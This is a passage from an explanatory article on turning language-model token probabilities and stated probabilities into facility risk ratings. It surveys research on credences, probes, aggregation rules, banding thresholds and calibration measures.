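Both models answered "heads" and "4" every time. GPT-4.1 came closest on the bingo ball and the date, where the gap in the specified version was under 0.03, but its probabilities were still about three and ten times too high, respectively. Asking for randomness usually helped GPT-4.1 but often made DeepSeek-Chat worse. For the playing card, it raised DeepSeek-Chat's probability for the seven of hearts to nearly 1.

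Toney-Wails and Wails also measured entropy, or how spread out a distribution is. A fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits, while GPT-4.1's distribution over answers to "roll a fair six-sided die" had 0.45 bits. The services returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so the entropy figures are rough for tasks with dozens of possible answers. The coin and die tasks have few enough answers to avoid this problem.

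Some of DeepSeek-Chat's recorded probabilities are hard to reconcile with its answers. If "4" had average probabilities of 0.3 and 0.593 in the two versions, ten 4s in a row would happen less than once in 5,000 attempts. Either the model drew its answers from a different distribution or the recorded figures measure something else. GPT-4.1's results are easier to trust, and they are enough to refute the event reading for these prompts.

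In follow-up conversations both models described the correct distributions. This fits Wagner and Abend's account. "Heads" is a valid reply to "Flip a coin", and a model loses no reward by giving it every time if its training rewarded valid replies one at a time. Risk rating differs from these tasks because the analyst asks the model to assess a facility, not to produce an outcome. A probability of 0.999 on "heads" doesn't show that the model would misjudge a coin's chances if asked about them, and the probability of "high" could still rise with a facility's danger.

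*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) tested models on prompts that contained the relevant statistics. One prompt described hospital workers, 18% of them in surgical wards, and gave the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression inside and outside those wards. On a multiple-choice question about the chance that a worker named Sam had anxiety, Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct option, 11%. In an open-ended conversation with the same statistics, the model picked anxiety as Sam's most likely condition, but then calculated a higher chance of burnout (14.56%) than of anxiety (10.54%).

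Mondal and colleagues found that completions often diverged from the known odds, and that irrelevant earlier events could influence them. This failure is worse than putting too much probability on the most likely outcome, because the token probabilities in such cases are wrong both as forecasts of a single outcome and as estimates of its chance.

### Asking for the probability instead

Wagner and Abend propose that models state probabilities as part of their answers, which they call second-order prediction. This removes the conflict between accuracy and honest reporting. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, an accurate model should always answer "heads" when asked to guess the toss, but "70%" when asked for the chance of heads. The analyst would ask for the probability of a serious accident within five years and read the number the model writes.

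The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, calls this "the only theoretically sound method", but the full paper makes an exception for a separate probability estimator trained for the purpose. It also doesn't claim that current models state probabilities well. Wagner and Abend argue that developers can fix bad stated probabilities by improving the model, whereas fixing token probabilities would require different training data or a different training objective.

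A probability that a model states in its output is itself a string of tokens. The model may round it, and a second run may produce a different number. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that any single stated confidence is one of several the model could have produced, so a report can't directly reveal a fixed confidence. The analyst can reduce this problem by asking many times and averaging the answers, but averaging won't remove a bias that affects every run.

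The order of the questions matters as well. In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) asked GPT-4o whether news about a company was positive or negative for its share price, and then how confident it was. GPT-4o stated higher confidence after answering "positive" than after answering "negative", even when Chen and colleagues accounted for the token probabilities and the later share price. If the two answers are equally probable, the stated confidence should not depend on which one the software happens to draw. An analyst can avoid this bias by asking for the probability of an accident without first asking for a rating.

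These replies show that stated probabilities can be bad, which Wagner and Abend accept. A stronger reply is that their argument concerns ideal models, and an imperfectly concentrated distribution can still contain information about the chance of the event. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Gu and colleagues found in 2024 that token probabilities were more accurate than stated ones on health questions, especially for smaller models. Other comparisons favour stated probabilities, so we can't tell from the theory which number is better for a given model and task.

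### The case for using token probabilities

In reinforcement learning, the penalty for straying from the earlier model keeps the probability below 1, and its effect is easy to calculate in the simplest case. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, "heads" is correct with probability q, and the penalty (the standard one, a KL divergence) has a weight of b. The best distribution then satisfies:

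new log-odds of "heads" = old log-odds of "heads" + (2q − 1) / b

If the earlier model was evenly split and b is 0.1, the trained model gives "heads" a probability of 0.88 for a 60% coin, 0.982 for a 70% coin and 0.9997 for a 90% coin. All three numbers are far too high as estimates of the coin, but they are in the right order, so the analyst could use them to rank coins. The calculation shows how the same training can make a model's probabilities poor estimates of events but good for ranking them. The ranking would fail if the earlier model favoured "heads" more for some prompts than for others, and real training is much messier than this.

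In a study of share prices using 100,000 news items, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers were right more often when its confidence was higher. They defined confidence as how far the model's probabilities for "positive" and "negative" were from an even split, and checked the answers against the share's return that day. GPT-4o was right about 64.5% of the time in the tenth of cases with the highest confidence, and less than half the time in the lower-confidence fifths.

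They also simulated a trading strategy that bought shares with positive overnight news and bet against those with negative overnight news. They measured success by the Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with their volatility. Using all the news gave a ratio of 4.24. Dropping the items classified with the least confidence, 18% of the total on average, raised it to 5.15, and a portfolio built from the dropped items had a ratio indistinguishable from zero. Selecting news by GPT-4o's stated confidence brought no comparable gain.

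GPT-4o's measured confidence rose when the prompt included a statement that analysts agreed on how to interpret a news item, but did not change when the prompt included unrelated words such as "certainty" and "conviction". This is evidence that the probabilities reflect more than the tone of the prompt.

Chen and colleagues nonetheless warn against reading the measure literally as a probability. Many token probabilities were close to 0 or 1, yet even the most confident answers were wrong more than a third of the time. Small differences near the extremes, such as 0.99 against 0.999, often carried useful information. On the log-odds scale, those two values are 4.6 and 6.9, which are further apart than 0.5 and 0.9 are on the same scale. An analyst who rounds probabilities to two decimal places may discard the information that ranks facilities best.

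This test is unusually easy to run on share prices because the outcome is known by the end of the day, whereas serious accidents at facilities are rare and may take years to happen. The study shows that token probabilities can rank answers by how likely they are to be right, but an analyst would need separate evidence that the probabilities rank facilities by danger.

### Confidence in a proposition

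On the confidence reading, the probability describes the model rather than the facility, so a model could be 70% confident and badly mistaken. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a credence from a belief about chances. For example, someone who is 99% confident that a coin is fair has a credence of 99% that the chance of heads is 50%.

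Hofweber and colleagues derive a model's credence from its next-token probabilities in three steps. They begin with the probability of "yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?", where p is a proposition such as "this facility will have a serious accident within five years". This is too low, because the model could also agree with "yeah" or "indeed". They therefore add up the probabilities of every way of assenting, including whole phrases. The total is still too low, because some probability is on answers that avoid the question. So they compare assent only with dissent:

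credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Counting only "yes" and "no" gives the rescaled Yes/No score that Granite Guardian uses as its "probability of risk". Hofweber and colleagues call this version an approximation. Their definition gives an engineering shortcut a philosophical interpretation, but it covers only "revealed" belief, meaning belief that shows in a model's answers, and doesn't work for a model that can lie.

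They also argue that many base models have no beliefs to measure, because a belief is defective if it is false, while a base model's internal states are defective only if they predict text badly. Even an accurate internal picture of the world would serve only to predict text, so it would not count as a belief. Training on human feedback can change this if it rewards truthful answers, because truth then becomes part of what the internal states are for.

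According to Hofweber and colleagues, a model has beliefs only because of feedback training. But if Wagner and Abend are right, that training also pushes the probability of "yes" away from any graded estimate. A tuned model may therefore have real credences that the formula overstates. A base model's probabilities are less concentrated, but Hofweber and colleagues' account doesn't count them as credences.

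Keeling and Street also consider and reject three principles that might connect token probabilities to credences. Their example is the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The simple principle uses only the probability of "Yes", and fails because "sure" and "absolutely" mean the same as "Yes". The additive principle sums the probabilities of equivalent answers. It fails because the model also puts some probability on irrelevant tokens, such as "Basingstoke", so the totals for yes and no don't sum to one. The normalised principle divides each total by the sum of the two, as Hofweber and colleagues do.

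Keeling and Street object that the normalised principle ignores answers such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure". These express an attitude to the proposition just as "Yes" does, so there is no good reason to discard them. But they are hard to include. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, we have to combine the probability of each word with the degree of confidence it expresses.

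Hofweber and colleagues exclude words such as "probably" and "possibly", arguing that they comment on the speaker's certainty and should be checked against the credence separately. The choice makes little difference in Keeling and Street's example. If the remaining 0.18 is on "No", excluding "probably" gives 0.70/0.88, or 0.80, and counting it as a full "Yes" gives 0.82. The choice would matter a great deal for a model that put most of its probability on "possibly", but the analyst can detect that case from a low answer mass.

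Keeling and Street's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model can give "Yes" different probabilities after two questions that ask the same thing, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight ..." A credence belongs to the proposition, so it should not depend on how the question is worded. Averaging over several phrasings would reduce the problem, but Keeling and Street want an independent reason to think that such an average measures the model's credence. They conclude that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and current methods might fail to measure credences even if they exist.

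Coherence is a partial test of a model's credences. An analyst can ask the model whether a facility will have an accident and, separately, whether it will not. Credences of 0.7 and 0.5 would be incoherent because they sum to more than one. Hofweber and colleagues cite a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which shows that for any incoherent pair, some coherent pair is more accurate whether or not the accident happens. In this example, 0.6 and 0.4 is such a pair. The Brier score, the usual measure of error, adds the squared differences between the credences and the truth (1 for true and 0 for false). If the accident happens, the incoherent pair scores 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 and the coherent pair 0.32. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.74 and 0.72. A model that aims at truth therefore has a reason to be coherent. Coherent credences can still be inaccurate, since 0.99 and 0.01 are coherent for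 any facility.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a more demanding test. If a model has a degree of belief about a case, one number should predict its responses to many different questions about that case. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 responses, including stated probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the responses and used it to predict the others.

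For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder's predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models' responses were noisier and harder to predict. Stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of the underlying number, especially in capable models, which supports Wagner and Abend's proposal.

An analyst could copy this design. A model with a 70% degree of belief in an accident should recommend an inspection if told to inspect above 50%, and advise against one if the threshold is 90%. If the probability of "Yes" predicts those decisions across many facilities, that is some support for reading it as the model's confidence. Smolin and Wilder used the models' responses, not token probabilities, so their results don't establish that token probabilities predict decisions. They also found that a model's beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned,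 so a probability read at the first answer token may reflect a different degree of belief from the one the model holds after reasoning.

### Readings from hidden layers

The last layer has to turn everything the network has computed into next-token probabilities, so researchers have also looked for signs of confidence in earlier layers. One line of this work has been called representation engineering since 2023. The basic method is to run a model on contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest statements, and record the activations, which are the numbers passed between layers. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and the position of a new text's activations along that direction serves as a score for the concept, such as honesty.

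A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Keeling and Street note that probes can predict better than chance whether a statement is true, so the activations contain information about truth. Keeling and Street don't think this proves that models have credences. The probes might be detecting some other attitude that correlates with truth, and a model could represent statements as true or false without representing degrees of confidence.

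*Auditing the Judge* compared the probability of a model's answer token with a probe of the model's activations. Three open models solved maths problems and then judged their own solutions. For each judgement, the study recorded the rescaled probability of "YES" and, at the same position in the same prompt, the activations of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens. The probe used the 32 heads that best separated correct from incorrect solutions in the training data.

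When reviewers could check only 5% of the answers, the probe's lead over the token probability was widest for Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, the easier of two problem sets. Reviewers caught 48.7% of the errors when they used the probe to select answers and 26.3% when they used the token probability. The two measures were sometimes close over the whole ranking. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, the AUC was 0.858 for the probe and 0.873 for the token probability, a difference too small to be sure of. The hidden layers therefore contained information about errors that was not in the token probability, but how much depended on the model and on how many answers reviewers could check.

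The result reversed when probes trained on one problem set were tested on the other. The token probability, which needs no training, ranked answers better in five of six such transfers. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop in performance. On MATH, the harder set, a probe trained on MATH had an AUC of 0.865, and one trained on GSM8K had 0.595. The token probability had 0.696, and a crude detector that used only seven surface features of the solution, such as its length and number of digits, had 0.771. The transfers also changed the models' numerical precision and the permitted length of their solutions, so the change of problems may not be the only cause.

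Even a probe that works well doesn't settle whether the confidence interpretation is right. A model's judgement of a solution usually agrees with whether the solution is correct, so a probe trained on correct and incorrect solutions could have learned to detect either the model's judgement or actual correctness. *Auditing the Judge* can't establish which of these its probe learned to detect.

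## How a distribution becomes a rating

An answer distribution over five ratings contains five numbers, but most readers of a risk register want one. For the facility whose probabilities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, an analyst could reasonably publish a 2, a 2.65, a 3 or a 4, depending on which mistakes matter most.

### Mode, median and mean

The mode is the most probable rating, which here is 2. The median is the lowest rating at which the cumulative probability reaches one half. It is also 2, because ratings 1 and 2 together have a probability of 0.55. The mean, or expected rating, weights each rating by its probability:

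expected rating = 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.15 + 5 × 0.05 = 2.65

This rounds to 3, so the choice of rule alone can move the facility up a category.

Each rule minimises a different loss, or penalty for being wrong. To compare them, suppose that the facility has a correct rating and that the answer distribution gives the true probability of each candidate. The expected losses are then:

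| Published rating | Chance of being wrong | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 2.65 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.05 |

The mode has the lowest error rate, which treats every wrong rating as equally bad. The median has the lowest absolute error, which counts how many steps the rating is off by. The mean has the lowest squared error, which makes a miss of two steps four times as bad as a miss of one. *REAL* (2026) includes a short proof of this last result. For any published rating v:

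average squared error = (v − mean)² + variance

The variance is 0.93 whatever rating the analyst publishes, so the best choice is v = 2.65, which makes the other term zero. If the rating has to be a whole number, 3 is better than 2 because it is closer to 2.65.

*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) applied these rules to language models and pointed out that the mode, which greedy decoding prints for a one-token answer, can be a poor choice when near misses are better than wide ones. However, the rules depend on the quality of the distribution. *TRACT* (2025) notes that taking the mean can still produce large errors after ordinary fine-tuning, because that training doesn't reward numerical closeness.

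If a service returns no logprobs, the analyst can estimate the mean by averaging sampled answers, as *RELISH* (2026) also describes. For this facility, the average of 100 samples would typically be within about 0.1 of 2.65.

An analyst who only wants to rank facilities by the answer to a yes-or-no question doesn't need any of these rules. *Tackling prediction tasks in relational databases with LLMs* (2024) uses the probability of the positive token as the score.

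### What the mean hides

A model that puts all its probability on 3 has an expected rating of 3, and so does a model that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5. For the second model, a rating of 3 still minimises the expected squared error, which is 4, compared with 8 for a rating of 1 or 5. But that model gave 3 no probability at all, and an inspector would want to know why its probability was split.

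The description may omit whether the chlorine tank is full. The model may also be confused about which end of the scale is dangerous. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that models sometimes read a probability scale backwards in preliminary tests, so the researchers stated in the prompt that a higher number always means more likely.

Publishing the standard deviation with the mean would distinguish the two cases. It is 2 for the even split, 0 for the certain 3 and 0.96 for the example facility.

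A narrow answer distribution is weak evidence that human experts would agree, unless the model has been trained on distributions of human ratings. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' distributions with human ones on news summaries that several people had rated from 1 to 5. It measured the gap by KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. If people split 60–40 between two ratings and a model gave those ratings 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence would be about 1.2. The measured divergence was 2.82 for GPT-4o and 4.94 for Qwen2.5-7B. Training Qwen on the human distributions reduced its divergence to 0.52.

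### Rules that keep the tail

For many uses of a risk rating, the upper end of the distribution matters more than the middle. The simplest way to keep that information is to publish the probability of a rating of 4 or more, which is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 for the example facility.

A high percentile gives a rating on the original scale. The 90th percentile is the lowest rating at which the cumulative probability reaches 0.90, which here is 4. The median follows the same rule with a threshold of 0.50. If each step of underrating is penalised nine times as heavily as each step of overrating, the 90th percentile minimises the expected penalty. The expected penalty is 2.85 for a rating of 3, 1.85 for a 4 and 2.35 for a 5.

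Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested a risk-averse mean for grading the quality of text. They subtract a measure of downside spread, the lower semi-deviation, because low quality is the bad outcome. For a danger rating the bad outcomes are at the top, so the analyst would add the upper semi-deviation instead:

risk-adjusted mean = mean + √(average of (rating − mean)², counting ratings below the mean as zero)

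For the example facility this is 2.65 + 0.76 = 3.41. The rules compare as follows:

| | Example facility | Certain 3 | Even split of 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.65 | 3 | 3 |
| Probability of 4 or more | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90th percentile | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Risk-adjusted mean | 3.41 | 3 | 4.41 |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, risk aversion slightly raised accuracy at picking the better of two responses, from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. These tests measure only how often the rankings are correct, so we can't use them to decide how much an analyst should give up to avoid missing a dangerous facility.

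Tail rules also depend on small probabilities, which are the least reliable. The 99th percentile can jump from 4 to 5 when the probability of a 5 rises from 0.009 to 0.011. The probability of a 4 or more changes smoothly, so it is usually the safer choice.

### Equal steps

A mean treats all the steps on a scale as equal, which they are not on Staffordshire's chart. To see how much this matters for the example facility, suppose that ratings 1 to 5 stand for likelihoods of 0.1%, 0.6%, 3%, 15% and 40%, each of which falls within its band on the chart. If the answer distribution gives the probability of each band, the facility's expected likelihood is:

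0.05 × 0.1% + 0.50 × 0.6% + 0.25 × 3% + 0.15 × 15% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.3%

This facility's expected likelihood of 5.3% is in the band for a 4, although its expected rating of 2.65 rounds to 3 and its most probable rating is 2. Two facilities can also rank differently by expected rating than by expected likelihood. A facility certain to be a 3 has a higher expected rating than this one (3 against 2.65) but a lower expected likelihood (3% against 5.3%).

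Averaging likelihoods makes the result sensitive to small errors in the tail, because ratings 4 and 5 have a fifth of the probability but contribute four-fifths of the 5.3%. The median, the percentiles and the probability of a 4 or more avoid this problem because they use only the order of the categories. If the analyst never defined the steps on the scale, these measures are easier to defend than a mean, which is best treated as a ranking score.

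### How the mean performs in practice

In 2023, Yang Liu and colleagues published G-Eval, a method for grading text with GPT-4. It was an early and popular use of probability-weighted scores. Wang and colleagues note that Liu's team described the benefits of the mean but didn't compare it with the mode.

Wang and colleagues compared the mean with the mode on pairs of chatbot responses for which people had already chosen the better one. GPT-4o and three smaller open models judged the pairs, in most tests on a scale from 1 to 9. The models scored each response separately, scored both in one prompt, or chose between them, with and without written reasoning. A method earned one point for ranking a pair correctly and half a point for a tie. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons across five datasets. These comparisons are not independent, because they share models and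 data.

Most of the gain came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored responses separately without reasoning, the mode gave both responses the same score in 17% of pairs. The mean scored the better response higher in 72% of those pairs, while each tie counted as half correct for the mode. Overall accuracy was 88.0% with the mean and 84.0% with the mode, and the tied pairs account for about 3.7 points of that difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mode tied in 35% of pairs, and the mean raised accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%. The two rules were about equally accurate on pairs that the mode didn't tie.

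Rounding the mean loses much of this benefit. GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.2% with rounded means, closer to its accuracy with the mode than with the unrounded mean. An analyst who publishes a mean of 2.65 as 3 should still use 2.65 for ranking.

*TrustJudge* tested whether using the mean makes a model's scores agree with its own direct comparisons. A pair of responses counted as a conflict if the model scored one higher but didn't prefer it in a direct comparison, or scored them equally but preferred one. With Llama-3.1-70B, printed scores conflicted with comparisons in 23.32% of pairs. G-Eval-style weighting by probability reduced this to 15.77%, and TrustJudge's own method, which adds a finer scale and rescaling, reduced it to 14.89%. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighting by probability.

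The measure favours any method with few ties, because it counts a tied score as a conflict whenever the model prefers one response. Breaking those ties at random would settle about half of them correctly. The gains in accuracy were less clear. On a five-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer to the human-reviewed score than the printed score was in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the model.

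TrustJudge's version of G-Eval doesn't divide by the answer mass, so it would rate the example facility, which has a mass of 0.80, at 2.12 instead of 2.65. A facility could then look safer just because the model was more likely to begin with a preamble. TrustJudge corrects this, but its printed formula applies the softmax to probabilities. Taken literally, the formula would pull the example facility's rating to 2.92 and put nearly every score on a 100-point scale close to the middle. The accompanying text describes converting the probabilities to logits first, which avoids the problem.

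### Token probabilities and requested percentages

In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang tested the mean on a much larger set of judgements. They had GPT-4o-mini rate 96,800 journal articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of research quality. The model rated each article from 1* (nationally relevant) to 4* (world leading) based on its title and abstract. They ran every prompt five times.

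Two prompts each produced a distribution over ratings. The first asked for a rating alone, and the distribution came from the token probabilities of the possible ratings. In one example, 3 had a probability of 0.9968, 2 had 0.0032 and 4 had 0.00005. Weighting the ratings by these probabilities gives an expected rating of 2.997. The second prompt asked the model to write out the percentage chance of each rating.

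The assessors had destroyed the scores of individual articles, so Thelwall and Yang compared the results with each department's average. Token-weighted ratings had the highest correlation in 24 of 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles. They were only slightly better than the usual method, which lets the model discuss the article and then averages its printed ratings. Asking the model for percentages worked much worse. In the health and life sciences, more than half the responses were identical, with 10% for 1*, 20% for 2*, 40% for 3* and 30% for 4*, and the other fields were very similar. Although that response gave 3* only 40%, the model rated those articles 3* more than 90% of the time.

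This result counts against stated probabilities, which Wagner and Abend recommend on theoretical grounds. But it comes from one small model released in 2024 and one prompt format, and Thelwall and Yang acknowledge that another prompt might have worked better. It shows only that a requested table of percentages can be almost useless even when the token probabilities are informative.

Expected ratings are also less precise than their decimals suggest. In one set of five identical queries, the token probability of a 4 ranged from 8% to 18%, and the expected rating from 3.08 to 3.18. Differences of a few hundredths between two facilities are therefore not worth acting on unless they persist over several runs.

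Thelwall and Yang recommend using the scores to rank articles rather than to estimate their grades, because the model's scores had a narrower range than the human assessors' scores and a different average. The same limitation would apply to an analyst's list of expected ratings for facilities.

### Reasoning narrows the distribution

Wang and colleagues also tested having a model write a short explanation before its score. When GPT-4o scored single responses on the nine-point scale, the average standard deviation of its distribution fell from about 0.82 points without an explanation to 0.31 with one. The spread also fell for Llama-3.1-8B in every format they tested. With so little spread, the mean and the mode are nearly the same.

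Wang and colleagues found that when models scored responses and the rating was the mean of the distribution, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.3% with the mean and from 69.6% to 72.2% with the mode. But small models needed the reasoning when they had to choose directly between two responses. Without it, the accuracy of one small model, Prometheus-2-7B, fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

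*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found instead that turning on thinking mode made small Qwen 3 models more accurate and about 6% more consistent when a prompt contained distractions such as a changed order or a popular opinion. The studies are compatible because Wang and colleagues tested models without a thinking mode, asking them only for a brief explanation. Reasoning can also improve a verdict while making its token probabilities less informative. Thelwall and Yang's results fit this account. The model's printed ratings were better when it could discuss the article first, but the token-weighted ratings from short answers were better still.

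Averaging the distributions that follow many separate chains of reasoning might combine both advantages. Wang and colleagues did not test this, since they used a single chain. Thelwall and Yang suggested averaging about 100 long answers but considered the experiment too expensive. All of these studies used models that are old by late 2026, so an analyst with a current model should compare the two approaches on a sample of facilities.

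### The range of the scale

A finer scale lets a model print more distinct scores, but they aren't necessarily better. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales across six benchmarks and several models. Scores on the 0–5 scale agreed best with human ratings, and scores on the 0–10 scale agreed worst. Models were also not fully consistent from one scale to another, so an analyst can't assume that a facility rated 2.65 out of 5 would get about 5.3 out of 10, and should never mix scores from different scales in one ranking.

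*TrustJudge* favours longer scales because conflicts between scores and comparisons fell as the scale grew from 5 to 10 to 100 points. But conflicts also fall simply because there are fewer ties. Wang and colleagues separated this effect from any other benefit of a longer scale by comparing rounded and unrounded means on scales of 9 and 99 points. For GPT-4o, the longer scale reduced ties between rounded means from 16% to 3% and raised their accuracy from 85.2% to 86.5%. The unrounded mean already distinguished the responses on the 9-point scale, so the extra points did not help, and its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.7%.

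A short scale therefore suits an analyst who can read token probabilities, because the mean rating can fall between whole numbers. Someone who sees only the printed answer may do better with a longer scale, although the mode is an exception. GPT-4o's modes tied slightly more often on the 99-point scale (20%) than on the 9-point scale (17%), perhaps because its answers clustered on a few familiar numbers.

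### Words and numbers

Many risk scales use words, and a model may not attach the same numbers to them as the people who read the rating. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and matched people's numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the other words higher numbers. "Possible" had the largest gap, at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. If such a model writes that an accident is "unlikely", a reader will probably imagine a smaller chance than the model would assign to that word.

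Petridis and colleagues also had models convert a number into a word and then, in a separate query, convert the word back. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by an average of 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Mistral-7B missed by 27, more than the average error of 25 from answering 50 every time. Converting a rating to words and back can therefore introduce an error of a few points with a strong model and lose nearly all the information in the rating with a weak one.

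Asking for an explanation usually made each model's answers more consistent from run to run, but didn't bring them closer to the human averages. In one trial, GPT-5.4 nano gave an explanation that concluded "impossible" meant a 90% chance.

The study covers words for probability, and words for risk are probably harder. Staffordshire's chart rates a 10% chance of an event as "high", although most people would call that event unlikely. The analyst can reduce this problem by putting the percentages and the time period next to each label in the prompt. The model may still apply the labels badly, but the analyst and the reader will know what each one means.

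### Cutting scores into bands

Organisations often want facilities sorted into low, medium and high risk, so the analyst has to divide the continuous scores into three bands. The simplest method is to fix the thresholds in advance. Dividing the range from 1 to 5 into equal thirds puts them at 2.33 and 3.67, which makes the example facility medium risk. Fixed thresholds are easy to explain, and a facility's category doesn't depend on which others are on the list. But they may not separate the facilities if the model's expected ratings cover only part of the scale. For example, if the ratings all lie between 2.4 and 3.4, every facility is medium risk.

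Quantile thresholds avoid this by fixing the share of facilities in each band, for example by labelling the highest-scoring 10% as high. They suit an inspectorate with enough staff to visit one facility in ten. The label is relative, so a tenth of the facilities will be "high" even if all of them are safe, and a facility can change bands because others joined the list.

Thresholds can also come from human ratings. Suppose experts rate a sample of 200 facilities and call 60% low, 30% medium and 10% high. The analyst sorts the same facilities by the model's score and places the boundaries at the 60th and 90th percentiles. The model's bands now have the same sizes as the experts', and the analyst can keep the resulting cut-offs for new facilities of the same kind. This is quantile matching, and its general formula is:

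matched rating = the human rating at the same percentile as the model's score

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared a version of this method with 16 others, using more than 60,000 scores from GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models on five sets of text that people had rated from 1 to 5. Quantile matching ranked first overall. On data held back for testing, its typical error was 0.53 points, 31% lower than the raw scores' error, and exact agreement with the human rating rose from about 42% to 55%. Methods that learn from examples as they arrive did about as well with 200 labelled examples as with the whole pool. All the methods did badly on a data set in which each item had its own grading criteria, so an analyst should probably fit separate thresholds for chemical plants and warehouses.

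The correlation between the model's ranking and the human one was 0.494 both before and after the correction, because matching percentiles can't move a lower-scored facility above a higher-scored one. Even a model that ranked facilities at random would have bands of exactly the right sizes after the correction, so the analyst must check the ranking separately.

A regression can instead learn the relationship from individual cases. In *MINDS at GSI:detect*, Giobergia (2026) used the logits of "yes" and "no" to predict what share of four annotators would find a gender stereotype in an Italian text. Trained on 180 labelled texts, the best version had a mean squared error of 0.110, compared with 0.180 for always predicting one half. The prompt also affected the error, which was 0.129 with an earlier prompt in which Giobergia mistakenly asked about misogyny. Like quantile matching, this method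 fits scores to human opinions rather than to how often accidents happen.

If the bands decide what someone does, the costs of errors can set the threshold. Let p be the probability that a facility is dangerous. Inspecting is worthwhile when the expected cost of missing a dangerous facility exceeds the expected cost of a needless visit:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a needless visit

threshold for p = cost of a needless visit / (cost of a needless visit + cost of a miss)

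If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold for inspection is 1/20, or 5%. Suppose the analyst counts ratings of 4 and 5 as dangerous and treats the example facility's probability of 0.20 as accurate. The facility then needs an inspection, even though its most probable rating is "low". If a miss is only three times as bad, the threshold is 25% and the facility doesn't need an inspection.

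This calculation requires a p that matches observed frequencies. If the score only ranks facilities, the analyst can still try different cut-offs on past cases with known outcomes and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

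## How well the scores match observed frequencies

A 5% inspection threshold makes sense only if about 5% of the facilities that score 0.05 later have an accident. Checking this requires many cases with known outcomes. Serious accidents are too rare to provide enough cases quickly, so most of the evidence comes from models predicting people's incomes, answering exam questions and comparing texts.

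### Outcomes that the description doesn't settle

Most tests of language models use questions with one right answer. A model that always answers correctly can assign each answer a probability of 1 and be perfectly calibrated. With risk, however, two facilities with identical descriptions can have different histories. If 10% of the facilities that fit a description have an accident, the best score for each is 0.10, and a model that gives each one a 0 or a 1 is miscalibrated. Cruz and colleagues argue that ordinary question-answering benchmarks can't reveal this fault, since they reward high confidence in the right answer.

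*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to gaps in the model's information, and points out that standard calibration measures treat the two alike although they call for different responses. If a score is 0.3 because the description omits whether the chlorine tank is full, the analyst should phone the site, but calling won't change a score that reflects chance.

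### Three measures

Suppose the analyst learns what happened to 100 facilities, to which the model had given only three different scores:

| Score | Facilities | Accidents | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of facilities:

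ECE = 0.50 × 0.08 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.23

Scores take many values, so researchers sort them into bins, usually ten of equal width, and compare the average score in each bin with the observed frequency of the outcome in that bin.

The model's Brier score is 0.186. This is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise. Giving every facility the overall accident rate of 0.15 would be more accurate by this measure, with a lower Brier score of 0.128.

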